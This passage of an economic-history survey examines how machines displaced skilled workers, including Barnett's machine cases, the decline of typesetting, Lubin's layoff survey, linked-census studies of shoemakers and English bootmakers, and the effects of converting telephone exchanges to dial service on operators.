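| Linotype, 1887–1903 | 4 | Grew enough to offset the machine after 1897 | Former hand compositors | Fell for a few years, then rose |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine, 1898–1905 | 4 on improved models | Rose by about half, mostly for other reasons | Skilled glassworkers | Rose |
| Stone planer, 1900–15 | 8 | Did not grow | Stonecutters in some shops, handymen in others | About half gone |
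| Owens bottle machine, 1905–17 | 18 on the latest models | Doubled, mostly for other reasons | Unskilled attendants | Fell by three-fifths |

Barnett named five conditions that decide how much skill a machine displaces: how fast the machine spreads, how easily workers can move within the trade, how far its lower costs raise demand, how many hand workers each machine operator replaces, and how useful the old skill is on the machine. He treated union action separately, as something that could change the result within the limits these conditions set.

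He doubted the view of many earlier economists that growth in demand often rescues workers. Among his cases, only the Linotype clearly created enough new demand to make up for the work it took over. He pointed out that wages are only part of the price of an article and the machine has to be paid for, so the price always falls by a smaller percentage than the labour cost. If labour makes up 60 per cent of the price and a machine halves the labour needed, the price can drop by at most 30 per cent. Employment would then hold steady only if sales doubled, and a 30 per cent price cut rarely achieves that.

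Barnett found that employers often kept hiring as machines spread, which weakened the economist J. S. Nicholson's claim that slow adoption softened the blow. Slow adoption does protect existing workers if employers stop hiring new ones. But a glassworks usually mechanised a whole line of bottles at once and dismissed its blowers together. Many of them owned houses in a town with no other glassworks, or had spent their lives on one type of bottle, and left the trade. Meanwhile, glassworks elsewhere complained that they could not find blowers and trained apprentices to replace them. Barnett estimated that a more modern rule on apprentices would have kept a thousand or more young men out of a dying craft. Membership totals do not show that the trade was dismissing blowers and taking on apprentices in the same years.

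Barnett studied too few machines to show which of the five conditions matters most. The Owens machine, for example, was the worst on two of them at once, since it replaced the most workers and had no use for their skill. Barnett thought that the number of workers replaced and the pace at which a machine spreads through the trade vary more than the forces that help workers, and so usually decide the result. His evidence fits that view, but he chose trades with old and powerful unions, and people without a union probably had less chance of claiming the new jobs.

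### Computers and the end of the compositor

Union compositors worked Linotypes for most of the twentieth century. From the 1960s, phototypesetting, which formed letters on film or paper with light, began to replace hot metal, and it was soon controlled by computers. Compositors had kept their work in the 1890s because journalists' copy had to be typed into the Linotype, and they did this better than untrained people could. Once journalists' own typing could go straight into the typesetting system, nobody needed to type the words again.

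Typographical Union No. 6, the New York printers' local, helped shut the city's newspapers for 114 days in 1962–63, partly over automation. In 1974 it agreed to let the New York Times and the Daily News introduce whatever equipment they liked, and in return the papers guaranteed their regular printers jobs for life. The composing rooms shrank as printers retired or took payments to leave.

This was close to occupational decline without displacement. The publishers paid to keep people they would soon not need, and young people who might have entered the trade lost the chance. The guarantee covered regular printers at two large newspapers, whose owners were eager to automate and could not easily move. Most other compositors had no comparable protection. Even the protected men lost the use of their skill, though this would not count as displacement under Barnett's definition as long as their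 pay held up.

London's newspapers resisted for longer, then changed abruptly. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International moved The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and the News of the World to a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists typed their stories directly into the system and members of the electricians' union did much of the technical work. The print unions went on strike, and the company dismissed the strikers, more than 5,000 people. They picketed the plant for just over a year before their unions called off the strike, and they did not get their jobs back. Only some were compositors, since the unions also represented press, clerical and distribution staff, so the figure doesn't measure how many people computerised typesetting replaced. Unlike the New York publishers of 1974, who had little prospect of printing through a strike, News International could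 keep printing, and British law by then restricted sympathetic action by other workers.

Retraining did not save the trade in Britain either. The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn studied Fleet Street compositors who learned the new equipment in the 1970s and found that they experienced the change as a loss of skill and of standing as men. Stein (2016), who draws on Cockburn's work in *Masculinity and Material Culture in Technological Transitions*, adds that the occupation disappeared in the second half of the 1980s, when desktop publishing let writers and designers produce the type themselves. Men who had learned the new keyboards therefore got only a few years' use from them.

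Stein's own research is about the men who ran the presses at the New South Wales Government Printing Office in Sydney. Starting in 1977, they moved from letterpress, which prints from heavy raised type, to offset lithography, which uses light metal plates. Many of them retrained willingly. The new presses were faster and some jobs were lost, but someone still had to load the paper, adjust the ink and pressure, run test sheets and judge the results. On the old machines this preparation could take several hours, and it depended on the operator's eye. Because running the new machines took the same kind of judgement, the men still thought of themselves as craftsmen.

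The comparison supports Barnett's view about the use of old skills, since both groups worked in the same industry at the same time. The evidence comes from interviews between 2011 and 2013 with 31 former employees, many of whom still worked in printing or publishing. People who left the industry unhappily may be underrepresented. The office was also a public employer that changed machines slowly. It closed in 1989, so the interviews are better evidence of how a change of machine felt than of how long the retrained men kept their jobs.

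### Following people after a layoff

Members disappear from union records once they leave the trade. Barnett estimated that at least half of the bottle blowers of 1907 had moved into unskilled work by 1917, but he inferred this from falling numbers without tracking individuals. In the late 1920s, American researchers began to find laid-off workers and ask what had happened to them.

Lubin (1929), in *The absorption of the unemployed by American industry*, published one of the earliest of these surveys. It covered 754 people who had lost factory jobs in three American cities in 1928, a prosperous year. Organised labour summarised the results in a statement printed in *Unemployment in the United States*:

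| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| Found work in less than a month, among those who found any | 11.5 per cent |
| Out of work for more than three months | Over 60 per cent |
| Out of work for six months or more | 32 per cent |
| Returned to the old job, among all those laid off | Under 10 per cent |
| Found work in the same industry, among those who found any | About a third |
| Changed to a completely different kind of work | 54 per cent |
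| Took lower pay, among men who found work | 48 per cent |

Trained cutters from clothing factories became petrol-station attendants, warehouse watchmen and clerks in meat markets. A skilled welder became a farmhand, and a licensed engineer looked after a public park. Few of the men over 45 found work. Fewer than a third of the workers got even temporary jobs while they searched, and most lived on their savings.

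The waiting times are probably too short because workers who were still looking for jobs had not finished waiting. If 60 of 100 workers found jobs after an average of four months and the other 40 were still looking after eight, averaging only the 60 would give four months, but the true average for all 100 would be at least 5.6 months.

The figures for pay are less bleak than the statement implies. While 48 per cent of the men took a cut, the other 52 per cent, whom the statement did not mention, earned as much as before or more. Its writers wanted shorter hours and a federal employment service, so they had reason to stress the losses, as the weavers' supporters in Parliament once had. Their examples do fit Barnett's account of skill, however, since men who could not use what they knew started again at the bottom.

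It is harder to say whether machines caused these layoffs. According to the statement, factories produced 42 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919 with 7 per cent (585,000) fewer workers, so output per worker rose by 53 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the previous twenty years. Machinery and better methods must explain some of the layoffs in Lubin's survey, but the reported results do not separate people whom a machine replaced from people whose employer had lost orders. Unlike modern layoff studies, the survey also had no comparison group of similar workers who kept their jobs.

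According to *Unemployment in the United States*, only 15 per cent of Lubin's 754 displaced workers found work in the growing trades of the time, such as garages, hotels, restaurants and beauty parlours, though many labour writers hoped that new industries would take up the displaced. The Depression had not yet begun, so the survey at least shows that finding new work was slow and often costly even in a boom.

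Machines displaced cigar makers more clearly than they displaced Lubin's workers. A hand roller shaped a bunch of tobacco leaves by touch, bound it, and wrapped it in a fine outer leaf without a wrinkle. The cigar machines that spread from about 1920 needed only attendants, usually young women, who did not have to know how to roll a cigar. The cigar makers' union refused for years to admit machine workers, and so gave up the method the typographers had used to keep control of their trade. But the old skill was of little use to employers with cigar machines, so the typographers' policy probably would not have saved many rollers.

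*Cigar makers-after the lay-off*, by Creamer and Swackhamer, examined what became of hand cigar makers in the middle of the Depression. The National Research Project of the Works Progress Administration, the agency that ran federal relief jobs, published it in 1937. The timing makes the study hard to interpret. A roller without a job in the mid-1930s might have lost his old one to a machine, but he could not find another largely because few employers were hiring.

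Another report in the same series suggests how much of the trouble came from the Depression alone. The Amoskeag textile company of Manchester, New Hampshire, went bankrupt and sold its whole property in 1936. It had employed more than 17,000 different people during 1935, in a city with a workforce of about 35,000. WPA (1939) researchers interviewed former employees late in 1936 and found that only about 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women had worked at all since losing their jobs. No machine had taken over these workers' tasks, so similar unemployment among cigar makers is not enough to show that machines caused it.

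The researchers could not find almost a quarter of the mill workers. Most of the missing had apparently left Manchester, and some had probably gone to jobs elsewhere. Two-fifths of the men who were found had done some work since the closure. With the missing men included, the share would be about 55 per cent if all of them had found work and about 30 per cent if none had. For women the same range runs from about 15 to 40 per cent. Leaving town may have been a displaced worker's best choice, but those who left were also the most likely to be missing from a local survey.

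## Shoemakers and their children: evidence from linked censuses

A national census, unlike a survey of one town, also covers the places people move to, so a researcher who can recognise the same man in two censuses ten years apart can follow him whether he stayed in Massachusetts or went to farm in Iowa. Researchers have used such links to follow American shoemakers from 1860, just before a machine began to sew soles, to 1880, and their sons to 1900.

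### Finding the same man ten years later

Census takers recorded each person's name, age, birthplace, occupation and household, but no identifying number. To link two censuses, a computer program takes a man in the 1860 returns and searches the 1870 returns for someone with the same name and birthplace who is about ten years older. This is easy for a man with an unusual name, but a John Kelly born in Ireland may have dozens of possible matches. Clerks also misspelled names and householders guessed at ages, which makes matching harder.

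To link the censuses, Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, relied mainly on a statistical model that weighs names, ages and the other members of the household. The model found 30,126 of the 1860 shoemakers, or 23 per cent, in both 1870 and 1880. Cockriel checked the results against two other sets of links. One includes only unique matches on name, age and birthplace, so it is much smaller but does not favour men with families. The other adds family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch, so it is larger but favours people whose descendants have researched them.

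The missing three-quarters include everyone who died before 1880, among them the shoemakers killed in the Civil War. Men who had common names, lived alone or whose families broke up are hard to link. Most linked samples consist of men because women usually changed their surname on marriage, though genealogies now help researchers trace some women.

These losses can distort the results. Suppose 60 of 100 shoemakers left the trade, and the program finds 30 per cent of those who stayed but only 20 per cent of those who left. The sample then has 12 of each, and the exit rate looks like 50 per cent. Wrong links raise the measured exit rate, because they join a shoemaker to a stranger, who almost certainly does something else. If half of all shoemakers really left and one link in ten is wrong, the measured rate is about 55 per cent.

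Errors like these do less harm when a researcher compares places. If one link in ten is wrong in both Iowa and Massachusetts, the gap between their exit rates shrinks by a tenth. Linking that fails more often for displaced men in one place than in the other is a bigger problem. Cockriel's three sets of links have different weaknesses but give similar results, which makes a serious bias of this kind less likely.

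### Seven hundred machines in 15 counties

In 1860 the United States had over 130,000 shoemakers, about 2 per cent of its workers, spread across most counties. Sewing machines had taken over the stitching of uppers during the 1850s, but attaching the sole was still slow, skilled work. Lyman Blake's machine of 1858 joined the upper, inner sole and outer sole with a single seam sewn from inside the shoe, which no one could do by hand. Gordon McKay, a businessman, bought the patent for $70,000 in 1859, and factories began using the McKay stitcher in 1861. It let a worker with little training sew soles 60 times as fast as a shoemaker could by hand. Because making shoes involved many other tasks, the machine cut the time spent on a pair by about a quarter, or by up to half in workshops that had already divided the work.

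The Civil War hastened the change. It drew men out of the industry and created demand for army shoes, according to DPLA's *Technological Advancements*. McKay leased his machines, charging $400 to set one up and a royalty of one to three cents depending on the type of shoe. He leased first to personal contacts and then through branches in Massachusetts, New York and Philadelphia. As a result, his roughly 700 stitching machines were in only 15 counties in 1870, and more than half of the machines were in Massachusetts. In 1871 they sewed about 40 per cent of American-made shoes.

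Shoemakers elsewhere met the machine as competition from cheaper shoes that arrived by rail or water. Cockriel measures a county's exposure by adding up the machines in all other counties, giving less weight to those from which it cost more to ship:

exposure of a county = sum over other counties of (number of machines ÷ shipping cost^θ)

Shipping cost is a multiplier, so 1.1 means that transport adds 10 per cent to the price. The exponent θ, the trade elasticity, sets how quickly sales fall as shipping costs rise. With an elasticity of 8, one of the values Cockriel tries, 100 machines count as 47 if shipping adds 10 per cent to the price and as 12 if it adds 30 per cent. Cockriel then rescales the result so that one unit is a standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. On this scale, most of Iowa has an exposure of about zero, the most exposed tenth of shoemakers have about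 2 or more, and Suffolk County, which contains Boston, has the highest at 2.5.

Cockriel compares shoemakers with other craftsmen in the same county, such as carpenters and tailors, and then examines whether the gap between the two groups was wider in more exposed counties. A simple comparison of shoemakers in Massachusetts and Iowa would prove little, because New England was changing in many other ways in the 1860s. The war, the railways and the growth of cities affected other craftsmen as well as shoemakers. Cockriel's comparison fails only if something other than the stitcher hurt shoemakers in particular, and hurt them more in the more exposed counties.

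### Where the shoemakers went

Americans changed jobs so often in these years that even a thriving trade lost half its members in a decade. About 51 per cent of the other craftsmen reported a different occupation in 1870 from the one they had reported in 1860. Among the linked shoemakers who reported an occupation, the commonest were these:

| Occupation | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|
| Still shoemakers or repairers | 44 per cent | 38 per cent |
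| Factory operatives, in any industry | 18 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Farmers | 14 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Managers, officials and proprietors | 7 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Labourers, including farm labourers | 6 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Carpenters | 1.5 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

Some men who called themselves shoemakers in 1870 only repaired shoes, and the census does not distinguish them from those who made shoes. Some who appear to have kept their trade had therefore stopped making shoes.

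Cockriel sums up the machine's effect as a gap of 23 percentage points between the most and least exposed tenths of counties in the share of shoemakers who had left the trade by 1870. The detailed results suggest a smaller gap. Each step of exposure added 7.6 points, or at most 19 points across the whole scale, and Cockriel also describes exit rates of about 54 per cent in the least exposed counties and almost 70 per cent in the most exposed. So of every 100 shoemakers in the most exposed counties, perhaps 15 to 20 left because of the machines, and more than 50 would have left anyway.

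The size of the effect also depends on several choices:

| Version of the estimate | Extra exits from shoemaking, per step of exposure | Property of men who had any, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.6 points | 5.8 per cent lower |
| Leaving out Massachusetts | 5.0 points | 5.3 per cent lower |
| Comparing with carpenters only | 9.1 points | 6.7 per cent lower |
| Comparing with tailors only | 3.2 points | 5.1 per cent lower |
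| Assuming a higher price for shoes | 2.8 points | 3.0 per cent lower |
| Using distance to the nearest stitcher | 7.7 points | 6.3 per cent lower |
| Links from unique matches only | 8.0 points | 6.9 per cent lower |
| Links that use family trees | 6.6 points | 5.6 per cent lower |

Massachusetts shoemakers were already leaving the trade unusually fast in the 1850s, when employers there divided shoemaking among specialised workers. Across the country, each step of later exposure to the stitcher was associated with a 2.2-point higher exit rate in that decade, before anyone had used the machine. This earlier difference almost vanishes without Massachusetts, so the 5.0-point estimate may be more reliable. The comparison with tailors probably understates the effect, because sewing machines were displacing tailors at the same time.

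A more serious problem is that the main estimate undervalues shoes. It assumes that freight was worth $38.70 a ton, or about two cents a pound, while by Cockriel's totals American shoes sold for about $1.20 a pair in 1870. Shipping adds proportionally less to the price of expensive goods, so if freight is valued at $100 a ton, distant counties look nearly as exposed as close ones, and the estimated effect on exits drops by almost two-thirds. Distance to the nearest stitcher predicts exits as well as the freight measure does. It is fairly safe to conclude that shoemakers near the machines left in greater numbers, but freight costs may not be the main reason, since wholesalers' contacts and travelling salesmen would also have reached nearby towns first.

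In the 15 counties with stitchers, about 19 per cent of the shoemakers of 1860 were working in shoe factories ten years later, compared with about 5 per cent elsewhere. Factory work paid less than traditional shoemaking, and factory hands were much younger on average. Cockriel calls these jobs largely temporary, but the share was still about 15 per cent in 1880, so many men stayed longer than "temporary" suggests, unless newcomers had replaced those who left. Compared with other craftsmen, shoemakers in exposed counties were less likely to take up another craft and more likely to become labourers or farmers.

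The census recorded no wages, so Cockriel estimates pay from the average for each occupation. Shoemakers in the most exposed counties ended up in occupations that paid 2.5 to 4.5 per cent less than those in the least exposed counties. The difference looks small because it is averaged over all the shoemakers, including those whom the machine did not push out. If the whole loss fell on the 17 to 19 in every 100 who left because of the machine, they moved to work that paid about an eighth to a quarter less. These estimates would miss the loss of a shoemaker who kept his trade but lost half his customers.

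Property is a better guide to how such men fared. The 1860 and 1870 censuses recorded the value of what people owned if it was over $100, about four months of a shoemaker's pay. By 1870 shoemakers in the most exposed counties were a few percentage points less likely to own that much, and those who did owned 15 or 16 per cent less. Cockriel equates the difference with 1.3 years of wages, at $304 a year, but that is true only for a man with about $2,600, roughly what other craftsmen with property typically owned in 1870. The average shoemaker in the sample had owned $1,286 in 1860, so the usual loss was probably well under a year's pay.

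Very few shoemakers moved away because of the machine. About 9 per cent of other craftsmen moved more than 100 miles in the 1860s, and the share of shoemakers who did so was no higher where exposure was greater. By contrast, Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant (2022), in *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, linked censuses to the archives of the Swedish iron industry and found that displaced ironworkers were more likely to move within Sweden. They ended up in occupations that paid around 10 per cent less than those of ironworkers who were not displaced, and moving seems to have reduced their losses. A shoemaker whose trade is dwindling can still mend his neighbours' boots and may stay too long for that reason, whereas a man whose ironworks has shut has a strong reason to leave.

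### What the sons did instead

A craftsman's son could learn the trade at home and later take over his father's tools and customers. Economists find that children still follow their parents into an occupation more often than chance would predict. In the 1850s, 29 per cent of shoemakers' sons were shoemakers ten years after the census recorded them living at home, while 21 per cent of other craftsmen's sons had followed their fathers' trades. In the 1860s, the share for shoemakers' sons fell to 15 per cent of those who reported an occupation, or 12 per cent by another of Cockriel's counts, while the share for other craftsmen's sons fell only to 17 per cent.

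The share of sons who followed their fathers into shoemaking fell nearly everywhere. Each step of exposure lowered that share by only about 2 points by 1880, and by less than one by 1900. Shoemakers' sons in Iowa were almost as likely to stay out of the trade as those near Boston. Cockriel estimates the sons' losses by comparing more and less exposed counties. This method can't detect losses common to both, so the estimates probably miss a large part of them.

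Many sons near the factories stayed in the industry without learning the craft. In 1880 about 40 per cent of shoemakers' sons in the 15 counties worked in the shoe industry, compared with around 12 per cent of shoemakers' sons generally. Few of them rose to better jobs there. McKay's firm and the shoe factories together employed about 80 machinists in 1870, but only one of the 164,740 craftsmen's children whom Cockriel linked became a machinist in the shoe industry, and he was a blacksmith's son. The number of foremen and managers in the industry doubled from 2,700 in 1860 to 5,400 in 1900, but sons from the more exposed counties were less likely to become managers in any industry.

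Sons from the most exposed counties were also about 3 percentage points less likely to be full-time students; the rate for the sons of other craftsmen was 14 per cent. This was probably because their fathers had lost income and needed the boys' earnings. Factory jobs could also have drawn boys out of school, as the cotton mills recruited weavers' children, but Cockriel finds the same drop in schooling in counties without stitchers, where there were no new factory jobs.

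These disadvantages lasted until at least 1900, almost forty years after the stitcher came into use, even though most of the sons had never made a shoe by hand. In both 1880 and 1900 they worked in occupations that paid 2 to 3 per cent less for each step of their fathers' exposure, or up to 7.6 per cent less in the most exposed counties. There is weaker evidence that they were less likely to own a home in 1900.

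### Counting the loss in years of wages

Cockriel also tries to put a value on everything a shoemaker lost, including future earnings and the chance to pass on the trade. Since no record contains that value, the calculation works backwards from people's choices. If more shoemakers than carpenters give up their work in one county, and the two leave at equal rates in another, then shoemaking must have become worth less in the first county. The amount depends on how readily people change jobs for money:

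loss = ν × [ln((1 − p) ÷ p) − ln((1 − q) ÷ q)]

Here p is the share of shoemakers who leave in an unexposed county and q is the share who leave in an exposed one, assuming that other craftsmen leave at the same rate in both. The parameter ν measures how much personal reasons matter relative to pay. If people will change trades for a small gain, ν is low, and a rise in exits implies only a small loss. Cockriel estimates ν from pay gaps and job changes across the country, and uses values of 1.61 years of a shoemaker's wages for adults and 1.40 for children.

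With exit rates of 54 and 70 per cent, the formula gives a loss of about 1.1 years of wages. Cockriel applies it county by county and gets a larger result, 0.88 years for each step of exposure, or 2.2 years in the most exposed counties. The headline figure for sons is 2.5 years, though the detailed estimate of 0.75 years a step implies 1.9. The fathers had spent years learning a skill that was now worth less, but the sons had longer working lives over which to earn less, so both lost about the same amount.

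These figures are rough. Cockriel's five estimates of ν for adults run from 0.79 to 2.36, and since the loss is proportional to ν, that range alone would put the fathers' greatest loss anywhere between 1.1 and 3.2 years. The method also assumes that people leave when a trade loses value. Handloom weavers mostly stayed while their pay collapsed, because few other employers would take them, so the method would have greatly underestimated their loss. American shoemakers had more alternatives, so the assumption suits them better.

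Total losses were $65 million, including $37 million for shoemakers and $28 million for their children. Cockriel compares this with about $95 million in production costs saved by the stitcher. Both sums are uncertain. The $65 million includes only losses beyond those in unexposed counties. The $95 million is based on a saving of 18 cents a shoe, which Blake reported in 1874 when he was seeking an extension of his patent and had good reason to make the saving look large.

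### Who gained

McKay gained most visibly, and later gave $15 million to Harvard. Shoe buyers gained too, since factory prices in Massachusetts fell by 37 per cent during the 1860s while output almost doubled. The industry's new workers came from poorer families than the old ones had. In the counties that later had stitchers, the typical father of a young person who had entered shoemaking by 1860 owned 40 per cent more than other fathers. For those who had entered by 1870, the typical father owned a third less than other fathers, and by 1880 he owned half as much as they did. New entrants' fathers had also been more literate than average before the machine arrived, and were less literate than average afterwards.

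The stitcher deskilled shoemaking, which opened it to people who could not have afforded to learn the craft. For a poor family's son, a job that needed no apprenticeship could be a step up, although it paid less than the craft had. Shoemakers' sons were still the largest single group of new factory hands, and for them the same jobs were a step down.

### English bootmakers, 1851–1911

English bootmaking went through a similar change over a longer period. The economic historian Hillary Vipond, who wrote *The Past and Future of Work* with Schneider, traced it using people's own descriptions of their jobs in the census. Victorian clerks sorted these into some 800 industries, and historians have mostly used those categories since. Vipond (2022), in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, sorts the original wording into about 15,000 kinds of work. This splits the single category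 "bootmaker" into cordwainers, who made boots in the traditional way; binders, who sewed the uppers by hand; and factory workers such as riveters and sewing machinists.

Her latest findings appear in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*. Between 1851 and 1911, about 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged. Incumbents were rarely displaced, and the old occupations shrank because young men stopped entering them. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that discusses the same research, puts total bootmaking employment at about 220,000 in 1851 and 213,000 in 1911. England's population doubled over those sixty years, so its share of workers fell from about one in thirty to much less.

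The preliminary results in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond 2020) sounded much harsher than Vipond's later account, with about 30,000 women technologically unemployed and 110,000 men displaced. These figures total 140,000, close to the later total of lost artisan jobs, but a fall in the number of jobs in the census does not necessarily mean that people were put out of work. Workers' ages in the census can help to tell the two apart. If men born in the 1820s are still cordwainers in 1871, in about the numbers that death and retirement would leave, but hardly any men born in the 1850s have joined them, then the trade is dying out without dismissals.

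The women may have had a harder time than the later summary implies. Organised workers kept the sewing machine out of English bootmaking in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858, and nearly every county then lost about 90 per cent of its binders. Sewing machinists, who did the same work by machine, were also mostly women, but their jobs were concentrated in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. A binder in Devon could have learned to use the machine and still found nobody nearby to hire her. The finding that young men stopped entering the trade does not show what happened to women like her.

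### Why the American and English findings differ

Measured in the same way, shoemaking kept its numbers in America as well as in England, so the two countries' totals are more alike than the conclusions drawn about them. America's manufacturing census shows the number of shoe workers falling by 29 per cent in the 1860s, from 123,000 to 87,000, but it left out shops that sold less than $500 worth of goods a year, and many shoemakers' shops had shrunk to that size or turned to repairs. The population census, which counted people, shows the industry growing from roughly 150,000 in 1860 to about 166,000 in 1870.

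Cockriel and Vipond also answer different questions. Cockriel measures how much worse shoemakers did near the machines than far from them, but not how many lost their work nationwide. Vipond counts jobs nationwide, but has no comparison group to show how many bootmakers would have left anyway. Both results could be true of the same place. In a trade that half the members leave every ten years, a machine can push out another 15 in every 100 and cause real hardship, while most of the fall in numbers may still come from fewer people joining.

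Speed accounts for much of the remaining difference. In ten years the McKay stitcher went from making no shoes to making about 40 per cent of American output, helped by the war and by leases that spared manufacturers the cost of buying machines. In England machines spread more slowly. Brooker (1986), whose *The Transformation of the Small Master Economy* covers 1887 to 1914, calls footwear one of the important examples of late industrial transformation in Britain. Workers' resistance helped slow the spread, and in at least one district thousands went on strike for over a year. If careers lasted forty years and nobody new entered the trade, retirement alone would have removed two-thirds of the bootmakers in about 27 years. Because the same loss was spread over sixty years, a fair number of young men could keep entering without anyone having to leave early. Vipond told Platypus Economics that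 she thinks the slow pace mattered a great deal, because it let older workers finish their careers in the trade.

In both the United States and England, the old jobs disappeared almost everywhere and the new ones appeared in only a few places, which made it hard for established workers to take them. McKay's leases concentrated the American machines in 15 counties, and almost half of England's new bootmaking jobs were in just two. American shoemakers generally did not move, and English bootmakers could avoid moving only because their old trade lasted long enough.

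The censuses also recorded different things. The American returns of 1860 and 1870 listed property, so Cockriel could detect losses among men who still called themselves shoemakers. British returns did not record property or pay. An English bootmaker who kept working for half his old income, as many handloom weavers had, would count as an incumbent who was never displaced. Vipond's evidence is strong on how many people did each kind of work, but it cannot rule out a long decline in the earnings of those who stayed.

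The two studies agree that sons in both countries stopped learning the craft well before their fathers' generation had left it. Only the linked American censuses provide evidence here of what the sons went on to earn. They earned a little less than other craftsmen's sons, and the gap remained in middle age.

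## Telephone operators: evidence from cities that automated at different times

Telephone operating was never a craft. Operators served no apprenticeship and owned no tools, and many stayed only a few years. But the loss of their work is unusually easy to measure. Automatic exchanges took over one well-defined task, connecting local calls, and each city switched on a date that local newspapers nearly always reported. For shoemakers, by contrast, Cockriel had to estimate exposure from freight costs.

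*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these dates to study 2,846 American cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920. By 1940, telephone companies had converted 261 of them to dial service, usually switching a whole city at once. After a city converted, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

### The switchboard and the dial

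An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. An exchange served up to 10,000 subscribers. The number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers, from about 500,000 pairs among 1,000 subscribers to about 50 million among 10,000. Dial telephones connected calls without an operator by sending electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

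AT&T, which ran most American telephones, began recommending dial equipment for large cities in 1917 and expected it to cut the number of operators there by up to 80 per cent. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, which needed more experienced women. Preparing an exchange for conversion took two or three years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes. About a third of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940.

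In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Many more women held the job at some point, because up to 40 per cent of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some time, so each conversion closed off a first job for far more women than it put out of work.

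National totals don't show the early job losses. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because the network was growing while parts of it switched to dial. The number fell to 153,000 by 1940, when most operators were over 25.

### Why similar towns converted years apart

Comparing cities is misleading if companies automated first where other employers were already hiring young women. City size was by far the best predictor of conversion. In a separate study of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the equipment improved and towns grew. AT&T's regional companies also decided for themselves when to convert. Lawrence, Massachusetts, was converted in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, was not converted until March 1939.

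Young women's employment was following similar trends in cities about to convert and in cities that would not convert for at least another ten years. The results also hold when Feigenbaum and Gross control for the job growth expected from each city's mix of industries. However, the cities that converted were larger and richer than the rest, so the comparison is good but not as strong as an experiment.

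### Finding women who changed their names

Most operators were single when a census recorded them, and many had married and taken a new surname by the next one. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of an operator named Daisy Fay who marries Tom Buchanan, as in *The Great Gatsby*. A program searching the 1930 census for Daisy Fay would miss her, or match her to another Daisy who had married a Mr Fay.

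They turned instead to the family trees on FamilySearch, where people attach census, marriage and birth records to their ancestors. A descendant who has attached an operator's records from two censuses has already linked them. Of about 157,000 operators in the 1920 and 1930 censuses, a little over a third had a page on the site. About half of those pages included a record from the next census, so some 27,500 women, or 17 per cent of the operators, could be followed from one census to the next.

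Women without children are probably the hardest to find this way, and they may also have been the most likely to make a career of operating switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross give more weight to the kinds of women the method tends to miss, but this corrects only for differences the census recorded. The chance of finding a woman did not depend on whether her city had converted, so a serious bias is less likely.

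They compared each operator with working women in her census district, an area of about 1,000 people, who were within five years of her age and had the same race, marital status and family origins. Ten years later, in cities without dial service, women who had been operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be working as operators. In cities that had converted in the meantime, the gap was about 16 points. The difference, nearly 9 points, is the effect of the conversion.

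### What the operators did next

| Age at first census | Still a telephone operator | Still in any work | Typical pay of occupation, if working | Moved to a lower-paid occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 8.7 points lower | 4.2 points lower | 5 per cent lower | 10.5 points higher |
| 16–20 | 5.0 points lower | 4.1 points lower | 6 per cent lower | 7.4 points higher |
| 21–25 | 7.4 points lower | 2.6 points lower (uncertain) | 6 per cent lower | 12.5 points higher |
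| 26 and over | 13.9 points lower | 6.6 points lower | 4 per cent lower | 9.0 points higher |

Women over 25 had the most to lose because they were the most likely to have stayed in the job. In every age group, conversion reduced the number of operators still at the switchboard ten years later by roughly a third. Among the older women, about half of that reduction came from women who were no longer working at all. Younger women were more likely to find other work, but those who worked had moved down the pay scale at least as far as the older women had.

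Few operators found related work. Conversion raised their chance of having another job in the telephone industry by only one percentage point, and it barely changed their chance of running a private switchboard for a hotel or department store. In Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum contrasts this with AT&T's public statements about retraining. Unlike the American shoemakers, operators in converted cities were slightly more likely to move away, though the estimate is imprecise.

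The estimates imply a smaller loss of pay than the article's description suggests. Ten years on, operators from unconverted cities worked in occupations that paid about 8 per cent more than their neighbours' occupations, while operators from converted cities worked in ones that paid about 2 per cent more, a gap of about 6 percentage points. The article describes the pay of exposed operators' occupations as falling by 5 per cent while that of their peers rose by 8, which suggests a gap of 13 points. "Pay" here means what women in an occupation typically earned in 1940, so a woman who kept her job at a lower wage would show no loss.

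### What ten years hide

The census recorded these women only once a decade, so it missed most of what happened after a dismissal. A 1933 report by Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, gives more detail on the first year. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had jobs elsewhere, most often in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less than before. In census data, a woman who was out of work for eight months in 1931 and typing by 1940 would appear simply to have changed jobs.

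The ten-year figures also understate the harm to the women who were still operators when their city switched to dial. Anyone recorded as an operator in 1920 counts as exposed if her city converted by 1930, even if she had quit in 1922. If, for example, 30 of every 100 recorded operators were still there at the conversion, the loss of nearly 9 jobs per 100 would fall on those 30, and about three in ten of them would have lost a job they would otherwise have held at the end of the decade.

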